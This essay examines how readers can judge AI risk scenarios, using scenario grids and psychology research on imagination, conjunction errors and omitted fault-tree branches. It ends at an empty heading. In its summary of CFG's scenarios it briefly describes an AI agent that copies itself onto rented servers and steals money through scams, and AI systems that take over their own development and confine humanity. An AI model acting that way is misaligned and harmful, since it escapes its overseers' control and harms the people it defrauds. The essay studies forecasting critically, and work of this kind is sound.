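Arguments about AI risk pass through a filter too. In 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere claimed that people had put more effort into developing arguments for AI risk than arguments against it. He pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI, employs people to communicate its research, while no institute of AI scepticism pays anyone to explain why MIRI is wrong. He wasn't accusing anyone of trickery. But he thought estimates of a 70 or 80 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

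A member of MIRI's staff replied that every widespread claim has been through some filter. People probably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but we can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. One would also expect many arguments for AI risk if those arguments were good, so their number means little without knowing what produced it. And incentives often discouraged people from arguing that AI is dangerous. MIRI had started out wanting to speed AI up, and it lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, when he decided that it had become too gloomy. Machine learning researchers, who far outnumber the people worried about catastrophe, have reasons to play the danger down. On this view, a reader who suspects a filter should take a few extra minutes to look for opposing arguments and then judge them on their merits, rather than stay uncertain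 no matter how strong the arguments look.

The reply is right that a filter doesn't refute any particular argument. Sempere's point is a reason to ignore how many arguments there are, just as a reader should ignore how many similar stories there are. However, the account of MIRI's incentives comes from an interested party, and part of it supports Sempere. The same staff member thought that academics and machine learning researchers had strong reasons to avoid the subject altogether. If so, some of the best counterarguments may never have been written down, and searching won't find them.

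This problem is worse with scenarios, because a reader can't search for a story that nobody wrote. In experiments, people often treat filtered evidence as if it were a fair sample. The reader therefore needs a way to work out what is missing.

### Building a grid

One way is to combine uncertainties in a grid, as the British officials did for their 2023 scenarios. Futures researchers call this morphological analysis. A reader of AI scenarios could start with five variables, each with two or three values:

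- speed of progress: slow, steady or fast
- leading developers: one clear leader, or several close rivals
- alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend): good enough for the systems in use, or not
- government response: light, national control or support, or international agreement
- speed of adoption: slow or fast

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, each a cell in the grid. The grid works best if the variables aren't strongly correlated. CFG began with 25 variables and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It left out job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how much AI systems can do without supervision. Nine yes-or-no variables give 512 combinations.

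The reader then puts each published scenario into a cell, based on the events in its story, and looks for empty cells. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the earlier version of the British set, is good for practice because it already scores its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Cooperation scores at most 3, and only in "AI Disappoints", where capability scores 1. So the set has no future in which AI becomes very capable and countries cooperate closely. Other collections may fill the gap, as CFG's does with its "Diplomacy" scenario.

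### The five futures of the Centre for Future Generations

Besides "Plateau", in which AI stalls, CFG's *The future of AI* presents four futures. In "Big AI", a few American companies sell capable AI agents and tighten their hold on the market. In "Diplomacy", an accident frightens the public enough that governments begin to cooperate. An AI agent called Nova, told by a user to make quick money, copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000, mainly through scams. In "Arms race", the United States and China build up secret state-backed AI projects until China moves against Taiwan. In "Take-off", AI systems take over their own development.

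CFG arranges all five futures along two axes, speed and concentration. The speed axis runs from progress that levels off into specialised systems to rapid growth in capability driven by automated research. The concentration axis runs from several competing actors to a single dominant actor that controls advanced AI development. In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, who wrote the scenarios, acknowledge that they haven't defined the axes precisely and that the positions are approximate. The axes help readers tell the five stories apart, but two variables can't show everything that matters. For example, both endings of "Take-off" follow the same path until 2030. In one, AI makes the world rich and people pause to decide what they want from the future. In the other, a superintelligent system confines humanity to an area the size of North America, and by 2196 only 220 million people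 are left.

Sorted by what happens in them, the ten endings look like this in the larger grid:

| Ending | Progress | Leading developers | Alignment | Government response | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A bright winter | Slow | Several companies | Good enough | Light | Slow |
| Plateau: Decentralised mayhem | Slow, with one late jump | Several companies | Good enough, but users strip out safeguards | National bans on large open models | Slow |
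| Big AI: The agent economy | Steady | Five American firms and a European rival | Good enough, with oversight | National limits on open models | Fast |
| Big AI: Silicon blackmail | Steady | Five American firms | Good enough, with oversight | National, with a US–EU clash | Fast |
| Diplomacy: Licensed utopia | Fast | A few licensed firms | Solved | International treaty | Fast |
| Diplomacy: Unstable pause | Fast | American and Chinese companies | Unsolved | US–China limits on releases, which erode | Slow |
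| Arms race: Hot war | Fast | Two rival states | Unsolved | National projects | Fast in the armed forces |
| Arms race: Multipolar world | Fast, then restricted | Two states, then three blocs | Unsolved | International monitoring | Slow |
| Take-off: The cognitive revolution | Fast | Two firms, then more | Mostly good enough | National support | Fast |
| Take-off: Loss of control | Fast | Two firms, then more | Unsolved | National support | Fast |

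None of the ten endings has one clear leader. On a strict reading of CFG's axis, the half of the chart for a single dominant actor is empty, whether progress is fast or gradual. "Big AI" comes closest, but it has five firms. This is a serious gap by CFG's own reasoning. One of its nine variables is "clear front-runner", meaning one developer at least a year ahead of all others. CFG chose it because a large lead could give that developer more time to work on alignment and make it easier for governments to step in. Readers have no story here for testing their ideas about whether a large lead would make AI safer or give one company or government too much power.

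The set also has no ending in which AI systems become extremely capable but hospitals, courts and ordinary firms are simply slow to adopt them. When progress is fast and adoption slow, as in "Unstable pause" and "Multipolar world", adoption is slow because governments have restricted AI. No ending combines slow or steady progress with alignment that stays unsolved.

Adding *AI 2027* to the grid doesn't fill any of these gaps. Both of its endings have fast progress and a Chinese rival only months behind. They fall close to the two endings of "Take-off", with alignment failing in one and succeeding in the other.

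### Why a cell is empty

A future may be missing from the published set because it can't happen, because it is possible but dull, or because it has been neglected. The set looks the same in each case, so a reader has to find out the reason. CFG discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and noted that a single combination often had more than one of these faults. Its methods page explains several of the decisions.

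A combination is impossible only if it contradicts itself. A reader can check by trying to describe, in three or four sentences, how it might come about. If every attempt contradicts one of the definitions, she can cross the cell out. If the attempts only sound unlikely, the cell should stay in the grid with a low probability.

Some combinations that look impossible pass this test. CFG assumed that, without an international agreement, there couldn't be both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China. Its list of variables defines a narrow lead as less than a year, and an American developer can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, there would be no American lead, which technically fits the definition of less than a year. CFG probably didn't have this case in mind, since the variable's name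 implies that America leads, but the case isn't absurd. The Government Office for Science says in "Slow Burn" that slower progress could make China more likely to overtake the United States.

CFG also rejected an arms race without automated AI research, arguing that governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. But governments act on what they expect. In CFG's own "Arms race" scenario, the American president launches a secret state project in 2026 after seeing an AI model find unknown flaws in widely used software, before AI has taken over research. A race could start the same way and continue for years after progress had stalled, though this may be improbable.

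Dull futures are harder to notice because they can be quite likely. CFG left out a future with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and to keep the number of scenarios manageable. The British set of 2025 has the same gap. Its two scenarios with the highest access score get 1 and 2 on safety, while the three with the lowest access score get 4 or 5. "Open Frontier", in the 2026 set, again combines the highest access score with a 2 on security. CFG's "The agent economy" is a partial exception, since it has open agents slightly weaker than the best closed ones and no wave of misuse. Powerful open models may lead to disaster, as a reader of all three sets could easily conclude, but these scenarios are poor evidence for it because one of the sets left out the alternative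 on purpose.

The Government Office for Science was equally open that it had deliberately avoided largely benign scenarios in its 2025 set. It did so because officials needed difficult problems to test their policies on, and because most of the experts it consulted thought that benefits would depend on government action. It didn't regard a good future as implausible. For the 2026 set it added "Augmented Growth", in which labour markets adapt and the economy booms, to give a more balanced picture.

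Conclusions drawn from a filtered set of scenarios can merely reflect how the set was filtered. In a press release titled *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, CFG pointed out that all the scenarios it examined involve significant change. But CFG had chosen variables that could alter major decisions and discarded combinations it thought irrelevant to policy, so a future with little change was unlikely to remain in the set. CFG is more careful in its summary of the scenarios, where it calls futures without disruption "unlikely". It also makes a better argument, that existing AI systems could change work and culture even if progress stopped. Readers should judge that argument by the evidence about current systems, not by how many of CFG's scenarios agree with it.

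To tell whether a cell is empty because that future is dull, a reader can check the methods section for the authors' reason. If they gave none, she can ask whether they would have had any reason to write about that future even if they had thought it the most likely.

A neglected future is one that informed people mention but nobody has worked out in detail. Limitations sections are a good place to find one. According to the 2026 British report, AI could become highly capable while legal, organisational or cultural obstacles keep adoption low, but the report's scenarios generally assume that higher capability leads to higher adoption. The 2025 set did include such a case, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scores 5 for capability and only 2 for use.

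People can fill neglected cells once they notice them. In August 2025, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published two detailed scenarios of futures that people often mention but rarely describe in practical terms. In one, society gets many of the benefits usually associated with AGI from powerful AI tools that stay under human control and have little ability to act on their own. Writing this out gives readers specific premises to examine, but it doesn't show that such a future is likely.

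### Giving the empty cells a probability

Neither CFG nor the British government gave its scenarios probabilities, so the reader has to supply them, using the chain rule. Suppose she gives fast progress a 40 percent chance, and slow adoption a 30 percent chance if progress is fast (both figures are invented). Multiplying them gives the combination a 12 percent chance, even though it hardly appears in the published scenarios. If she had already divided 100 percent among the published scenarios, she now has to take those 12 points from them.

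She doesn't need to do this for all 72 cells. Most questions depend on only two or three of the variables, and a coarse division is often enough. The LEAP survey of AI experts, for instance, uses just three scenarios of progress. She should also keep some probability for futures that depend on something outside the grid. CFG, for example, considered and dropped variables for a public backlash in which over 70 percent of people in America, Europe and China want to stop AI progress, and for at least half of Americans believing that AI systems are conscious.

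## Experiments on imagining and reading about future events

To fill in a grid, a reader has to judge how likely each future is, and the scenarios she has read may already have changed her judgement. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people think an event more likely after picturing it, even when they have learned nothing new about it. Readers of a long AI scenario have to picture a great deal. But most of the experiments used brief tasks and familiar kinds of event, so applying their results to someone who has just finished *AI 2027* requires some care.

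### Elections, arrests and diseases

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, although neither group learned anything new about the candidates from the task.

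In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to one of the major end-of-season games, but the two groups predicted similar win-loss records. The effect of imagining may be stronger for a single event that is easy to picture than for a total that builds up over months.

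Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, and thought the event came to seem likely because people had worked out what could cause it. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, but explaining it made no difference. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

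Derek Koehler offered a different account in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), which reviewed studies that asked people to explain or imagine a possibility. Across these studies, people became more confident that the possibility was true. Koehler argued that they do the task by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how well it fits the evidence. The assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. This is close to the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticized. People who receive an explanation from somebody else also tend to become more confident, according to Tešić and Hahn, and readers of a scenario are mostly in that position.

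If availability is the cause, an AI scenario with memorable scenes should raise belief more than a dry one. Koehler's account implies that a dry scenario can also raise belief, as long as readers accept its premises while they read.

Imagining can also affect what people do. In a 1982 study, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and both groups came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. In a field test, the researchers also found that homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later got the chance. The field test is good evidence that a few minutes of imagining can have consequences outside a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about probability judgements, because picturing an evening of cable television could simply make people want it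 more.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to imagine having the symptoms of a disease. When the symptoms were easy to picture, these people thought they were more likely to catch the disease than did people who had only read a description. When the symptoms were hard to picture, they thought they were less likely to catch it. Sherman and colleagues concluded that people were using the ease or difficulty of imagining the symptoms as a clue to how likely they were to catch the disease.

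Readers who try to describe the futures missing from a published set can be misled by how hard the task is. Someone who struggles to write four sentences about a decade in which AI stalls may judge a stall less likely because the sentences came slowly. Sometimes the difficulty is informative, because every attempt runs into a contradiction. But she may be struggling only because she has read ten stories about fast progress and none about slow progress.

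### Imagining the same event again

People often encounter a popular scenario more than once, through podcasts, reviews and arguments online. Szpunar and Schacter's *Get Real* (2013) tested the effect of repetition when people imagine events in their own lives. Thirty students at Boston University listed people, places and objects they knew well, and the researchers combined these at random. Each student then had 12.5 seconds to imagine each of 90 events that could happen in the next five years, such as meeting a particular friend at a stadium with a phone in hand. The students were told to imagine a third of the events as pleasant, a third as unpleasant and a third as neutral.

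The next day, the students imagined half of the events four times and the other half once, and rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5. Unpleasant events averaged 2.27 when imagined once that day and 2.77 when imagined four times. Pleasant events averaged 2.47 and 2.81. Neutral events averaged 2.66 and 2.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

At first, the students found emotional events less plausible than neutral ones, but after four rounds the difference had disappeared. The first ratings, though, agreed better with what the students expected of their own lives. When the researchers asked 15 of them, they expected only 18 percent of their experiences over the next five years to be negative and 44 percent to be neutral.

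The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to find the repeated events more arousing, easier to imagine and more detailed. These are correlations among 30 people, and Szpunar and Schacter warn against inferring causes from them. They asked about plausibility instead of likelihood because they feared that likelihood ratings for such specific events would all be at the bottom of the scale. A person can come to find an event more plausible without changing the probability they would give it.

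Still, the result suggests a second way to double count evidence. A reader may know that five articles about the same scenario contain one set of evidence and update on it only once. But if the scenario frightens her, its ending could still feel more plausible each time she goes back over it.

### How an invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who introduced the availability heuristic, also tested whether people obey the conjunction rule. Their best-known test, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more likely, since every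 feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose it. Linda's description fits a feminist but not a typical bank teller, so the added detail makes the second option match her better.

A detail can also make an event seem more likely by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a mild-mannered but secretive businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank several possible findings by likelihood. For one group, one of the findings was that he had killed an employee. For the other, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. In the first group, 23 percent thought the killing more likely than his being a drug addict, compared with 50 percent in the group that read the motive. In similar problems, adding a motive tended to raise estimates when it was reasonable and fairly likely but hadn't already occurred to people. AI scenario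 writers supply motives of this kind for companies, presidents and AI systems.

The most relevant experiments tested forecasts. In April 1982 the researchers asked 245 students questions about the following year, and in July they asked similar questions of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some participants in the experiments estimated the probability of an outcome alone, while others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The averages are geometric means, which suit answers that range from hundredths of a percent to 50 percent.

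| Outcome in 1983 | Alone | Added cause | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

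Despite their experience, the forecasters gave an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave a diplomatic break for any reason.

It is less clear which group was wrong. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted himself. Someone who hadn't thought of Poland could sensibly have raised his estimate after reading about a believable route to a diplomatic break. In that case the mistake was mostly in the lower figure, which came from people who had overlooked that route. No break came in 1983, but the estimates were so small that this is almost no evidence of which group was closer. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people overestimate events that are easy to picture, underestimate events that are hard to picture, or do both.

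The same uncertainty applies to anyone whose probability estimate rises after reading *AI 2027*. The size of the increase doesn't show whether a good story swayed them or their earlier estimate was too low because they had never thought about how AI could speed up its own development.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help people set limits on a probability, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Besides the effect of added detail, they pointed out that scenarios are biased towards outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan that works. A plan can fail in many unlikely ways, and no single story covers them all. *AI 2040*, for example, describes a treaty between America and China that succeeds. The treaty could collapse over a bad inspection, a change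 of president or a quarrel about Taiwan, and the total probability of collapse could be high even if each of these failures seems unlikely.

### Whether people misread the question

Critics have argued that many people in these experiments understood the words differently than the researchers intended. If the list includes "a bank teller who is a feminist", "a bank teller" might seem to mean one who isn't. To guard against this, the researchers asked 119 new students to rate the likelihood of each statement separately, which gives no reason to read the shorter one so narrowly. Still, 82 percent rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

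People might also read "and" as "given". In one problem, 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65 percent of the students gave it the higher figure. They may have been estimating what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, which can be higher. The researchers put that question directly to another 55 students, whose average answer was 59 percent, but the students who had made the error had given an average of only 45 percent for the second group.

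So the students hadn't all swapped one question for the other. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the conditional figure came to mind first and raised their answers. The averages would also fit if some students read "and" as "given" and others understood it correctly. This dispute matters less to readers of scenarios than to psychologists. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* and means to report how likely the ending is, but instead reports how likely it is given everything that came before it, will overestimate it whether she misread the question or only let the conditional figure influence her.

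In one test, researchers offered students money and avoided the word "probability." They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which they would roll 20 times. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can't appear unless the shorter one does too. Among 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, presumably because the extra green seemed to fit a mostly green die.

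The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such errors can disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's wider research programme but not with his wish to overturn the original findings. The original paper contains some of the best evidence for the effect of frequencies. When the health survey question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent of the students made the error. When it first asked them to estimate how many of the 100 men were over 55, the figure fell to 11 percent. Tversky and Kahneman think the error becomes less common because counting people makes it easy to see that one group is part of the other. Their critics think it is because a question about numbers leaves less doubt about what the questioner meant.

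The researchers built their problems to produce errors, and said the famous percentages don't show how common the errors are elsewhere. Training helped when the overlap was easy to see. Only 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got a simple version of the Linda problem wrong. But the forecasters in Istanbul couldn't notice the overlap, because they never saw the two versions side by side. Most readers of a scenario are in the same situation, since nobody asks them at the same time about the outcome without the story.

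### Pathways with numbers attached

Describing the pathways to an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) ran seven main and six supplementary experiments in which people learned the probability of each pathway to an outcome. Each pathway is less probable than the outcome itself, and people who saw these smaller numbers lowered their estimate of the whole. For example, a hypothetical 12 percent risk may sound smaller when a leaflet divides it into four causes at 3 percent each.

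This seems to conflict with the result from Istanbul, where forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland gave higher estimates than those who didn't. The results probably differ because the forecasters read about a cause with no probability attached and could judge it only by its plausibility, while Karmarkar and Kupor's participants saw how small the probability of each pathway was. A reader who turns a scenario into a list of premises and percentages therefore avoids one bias but risks another. Carlsmith's table of six premises may make her estimate too low, just as a month-by-month story may make it too high, even if the figures are correct.

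### Stories about the reader's own life

Most AI scenarios describe events that happen to invented companies and distant governments. A story about oneself may have a stronger effect. *Imagining a Personalized Scenario Selectively Increases Perceived Risk of Viral Transmission* reports an experiment with 546 US residents during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Scimex's *Imagining yourself hosting a dinner party might help you better understand COVID-19*, one group imagined hosting a dinner party where a sick guest infected them and exposed everyone else. Another group imagined the same thing happening to a fictional character. Older adults thought the risk of transmission was higher after imagining the personal version. The extra worry may have benefited them, since they were also far more likely to die of the disease.

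In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write such stories. Users describe their circumstances, and the program writes an opening in which some event affects their life, then suggests the next few words whenever they pause. The researchers tested it in two experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) and one on attacks on satellites (894 participants). In each, one group used the program to write a story about the topic, a second read a story by experts, and a third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

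In the first experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, they wrote about a day when a cyberattack on satellites disrupted payments and navigation. Afterwards, all three groups answered questions about how close the issue felt to their own lives and which policies they supported. The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

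| Effect of writing a story with the program | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| On closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| On closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| On policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| On policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 would move an average member of the reading group to about the 64th percentile of that group. The effect on closeness was almost the same in both experiments. This is partly to be expected, though, because one question asked whether people could clearly imagine funding cuts affecting them personally, and they had just spent six minutes doing so.

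The effect on attitudes was much less consistent. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years. Participants who knew little about science funding changed their attitudes by 0.32 compared with the story readers, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs. But the researchers didn't control how settled people's views were, and they used different attitude questions in the two experiments. The comparison stories differed too. The one in the first experiment, about a new therapy that cured a girl of cancer, had nothing to do with waiting lists.

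Vivid details sometimes made the stories less believable. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaint. Implausibility was the most common complaint in the satellite experiment, where one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes changed most in that experiment. The people who complained may not have been the ones who changed their minds, but a story can evidently change readers' attitudes on average even when many of them find it overdone.

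None of the main measures was an estimate of probability. Someone may want more spending on satellite security because she realises an attack would be worse than she had thought, even if she thinks it no more likely. Similarly, a reader can reasonably learn from *AI 2027* that a rapid takeover would be terrible without learning anything about whether it will happen. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured everything straight after the task, so their results can't show whether the effects last. Both of the futures they tested were bad ones.

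### Reading about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used material closer to what readers of AI scenarios encounter. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions on one theme: AI as a threat to human existence, the harms AI already causes, or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

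The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points, but this could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

These changes are small, and the question was ambiguous because it asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone who came to believe from a headline that a catastrophe was possible could raise her rating and still think it very improbable. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added a separate question about whether each outcome would occur within ten years. The effects they report for this question in the main text concern immediate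 harms such as misinformation and are inconsistent, so they provide little evidence about whether people came to expect a catastrophe.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual standard of significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, accepts this as evidence about individuals. It adds that stories about the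 future could still influence which problems institutions fund and regulate, and that nobody has established how much the vividness of such stories contributes.

An alarming story also doesn't necessarily lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Concern is again different from a probability, and Trippenbach and Scala have a practical interest in the answer because they work for an organisation that wants to mobilise people.

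Stories about AI can also help people think of more possibilities. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), participants named harms that AI might do in medicine, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. People who had no story concentrated on a few obvious ones, mainly worse health, loss of services and breaches of privacy. Those who read stories named a wider range, and those who also discussed them named the widest. The researchers measured this range with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more types. The three groups scored 2.3, 2.9 and 3.7, equivalent to an even spread over about five, eight and 13 types.

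Some of the harms that only the discussion group mentioned, such as political ones, might be very unlikely. But a reader can't judge how likely a possibility is if she hasn't thought of it, and the forecasters in Istanbul may have needed help thinking of such possibilities. The stories widened people's thinking about one technology in one field. A set of scenarios that all follow the same path could narrow readers' thinking instead.

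### From a short text to a long scenario

Hoes and Gilardi's participants read a few sentences, and Carroll's students imagined an upcoming election. *AI 2027* is far longer and gives its readers much more to imagine, which could make its effect stronger. It also contains arguments and data, so a reader's belief in the scenario may rise for good reasons. People who choose to read it often know the subject well, and in the science funding experiment, participants with that kind of knowledge tended to change their attitudes less.

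To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to ask people for probabilities before and after they read a full scenario, and again some weeks later. They would also need a second group to read the same arguments and data without the story. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people were persuaded by the evidence or by the vividness of the story.

The existing experiments don't show how much a reader should correct her estimates. In 1982, one group of forecasters gave an average estimate about three times as high as another group's, but that doesn't justify dividing every estimate by three. A reader can instead work out how much evidence her change of mind requires. Suppose she gave some event in *AI 2027* a 5 percent chance before reading and gives it 15 percent afterwards. Her odds have gone from 0.053 to 0.176, so she needs evidence that is about 3.4 times as probable if the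 event is coming as if it isn't. A measurement she hadn't seen or a route to the event that she had left out of her first estimate might justify that change, but remembering the scene clearly doesn't.

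## Experiments on omitted branches and one-sided evidence

A reader also has to allow for the scenarios that nobody wrote. Engineers face a similar problem when they list the ways a machine can fail. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes into branches, and they may leave a branch out. Psychologists have used fault trees, medical cases and lawsuits to test whether people notice missing information and how far they adjust for it.

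### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a tree of possible reasons a car fails to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree, which had seven main branches: a weak battery, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition system, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". They estimated how many of 100 hypothetical cases belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

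Removing branches from the diagram doesn't change why cars break down, so every case that belonged to a missing branch should move to "all other problems". Suppose, with invented figures, that the first group assigns 35 cases to the three branches missing from the second group's diagram and eight to "all other problems". The second group should then put 43 cases under "all other problems". In the experiment, people put too few cases there and too many under the branches they could still see. Students and garage mechanics both made this mistake.

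Knowing the subject helps somewhat. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a comparison of experts and laymen, people who knew more were more accurate and less biased when a tree was incomplete, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the possible reasons for the error. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which causes belong under which branch (ambiguity), or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). That trust can be sensible. A car manual probably lists the common faults, so a small figure for "all other problems" may be right. But the same trust would mislead a reader of CFG's scenarios, because CFG left out one future, in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, for reasons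 other than its probability.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such errors in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing particular possibilities in a description, which Tversky and Koehler called "unpacking", usually raises the probability people assign. For example, "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" usually seems more likely than "death due to an accident", though they mean the same thing.

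In the theory, each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare A with its alternative B, the probability they give A is

judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Unpacking A raises its support and so its judged probability. Unpacking B lowers the judged probability of A.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told both groups that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should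 add up to 100 percent.

The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 percent. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, although these covered the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis fell from 31 percent to 16. Any doctor would know about appendicitis, but many apparently gave it too little weight when it wasn't listed.

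In a second test, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of just one outcome.

| Outcome for the patient | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
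| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes will happen, so the total should be 100 percent. The formula explains the excess. Suppose each outcome has a support of 1 when someone names it, but the other three, lumped together as "something else", have a support of only 2 instead of 3. Each group then gives its own outcome a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33 percent, and the total is 133 percent.

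With only two possibilities, both sides of the comparison are equally vague, and the theory predicts that the estimates will add up to 100 percent. Estimates from medical students in Toronto matched this prediction closely. They gave the same patient a 78 percent chance of surviving his hospital stay if asked about survival and a 21 percent chance of dying if asked about death, for a total of 99 percent.

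One objection is that people may take the question as a hint, assuming that a researcher who asks about a particular outcome has some reason to expect it. The physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, which makes that explanation less likely. Tversky and Koehler also ran an experiment where the question could not give a hint. People took the last digit of their own phone number and estimated what percentage of couples had that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

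The effect can also influence decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. Both versions of the case included a note that many diagnoses were possible. Twenty percent said they would order the scan when the note gave only sinusitis as an example, compared with 32 percent when it also listed four more serious conditions.

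Unpacking a description can also make it seem less likely, if the listed examples are improbable. Karmarkar and Kupor similarly found that people lower their estimate of an outcome after seeing how improbable each pathway to it is. Someone who wants to estimate "anything else" fairly should therefore begin with its most plausible contents. A reader who fills it with implausible ones, such as alien contact and a worldwide ban on electricity, will probably estimate its probability as close to zero.

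### How the number of options affects the answer

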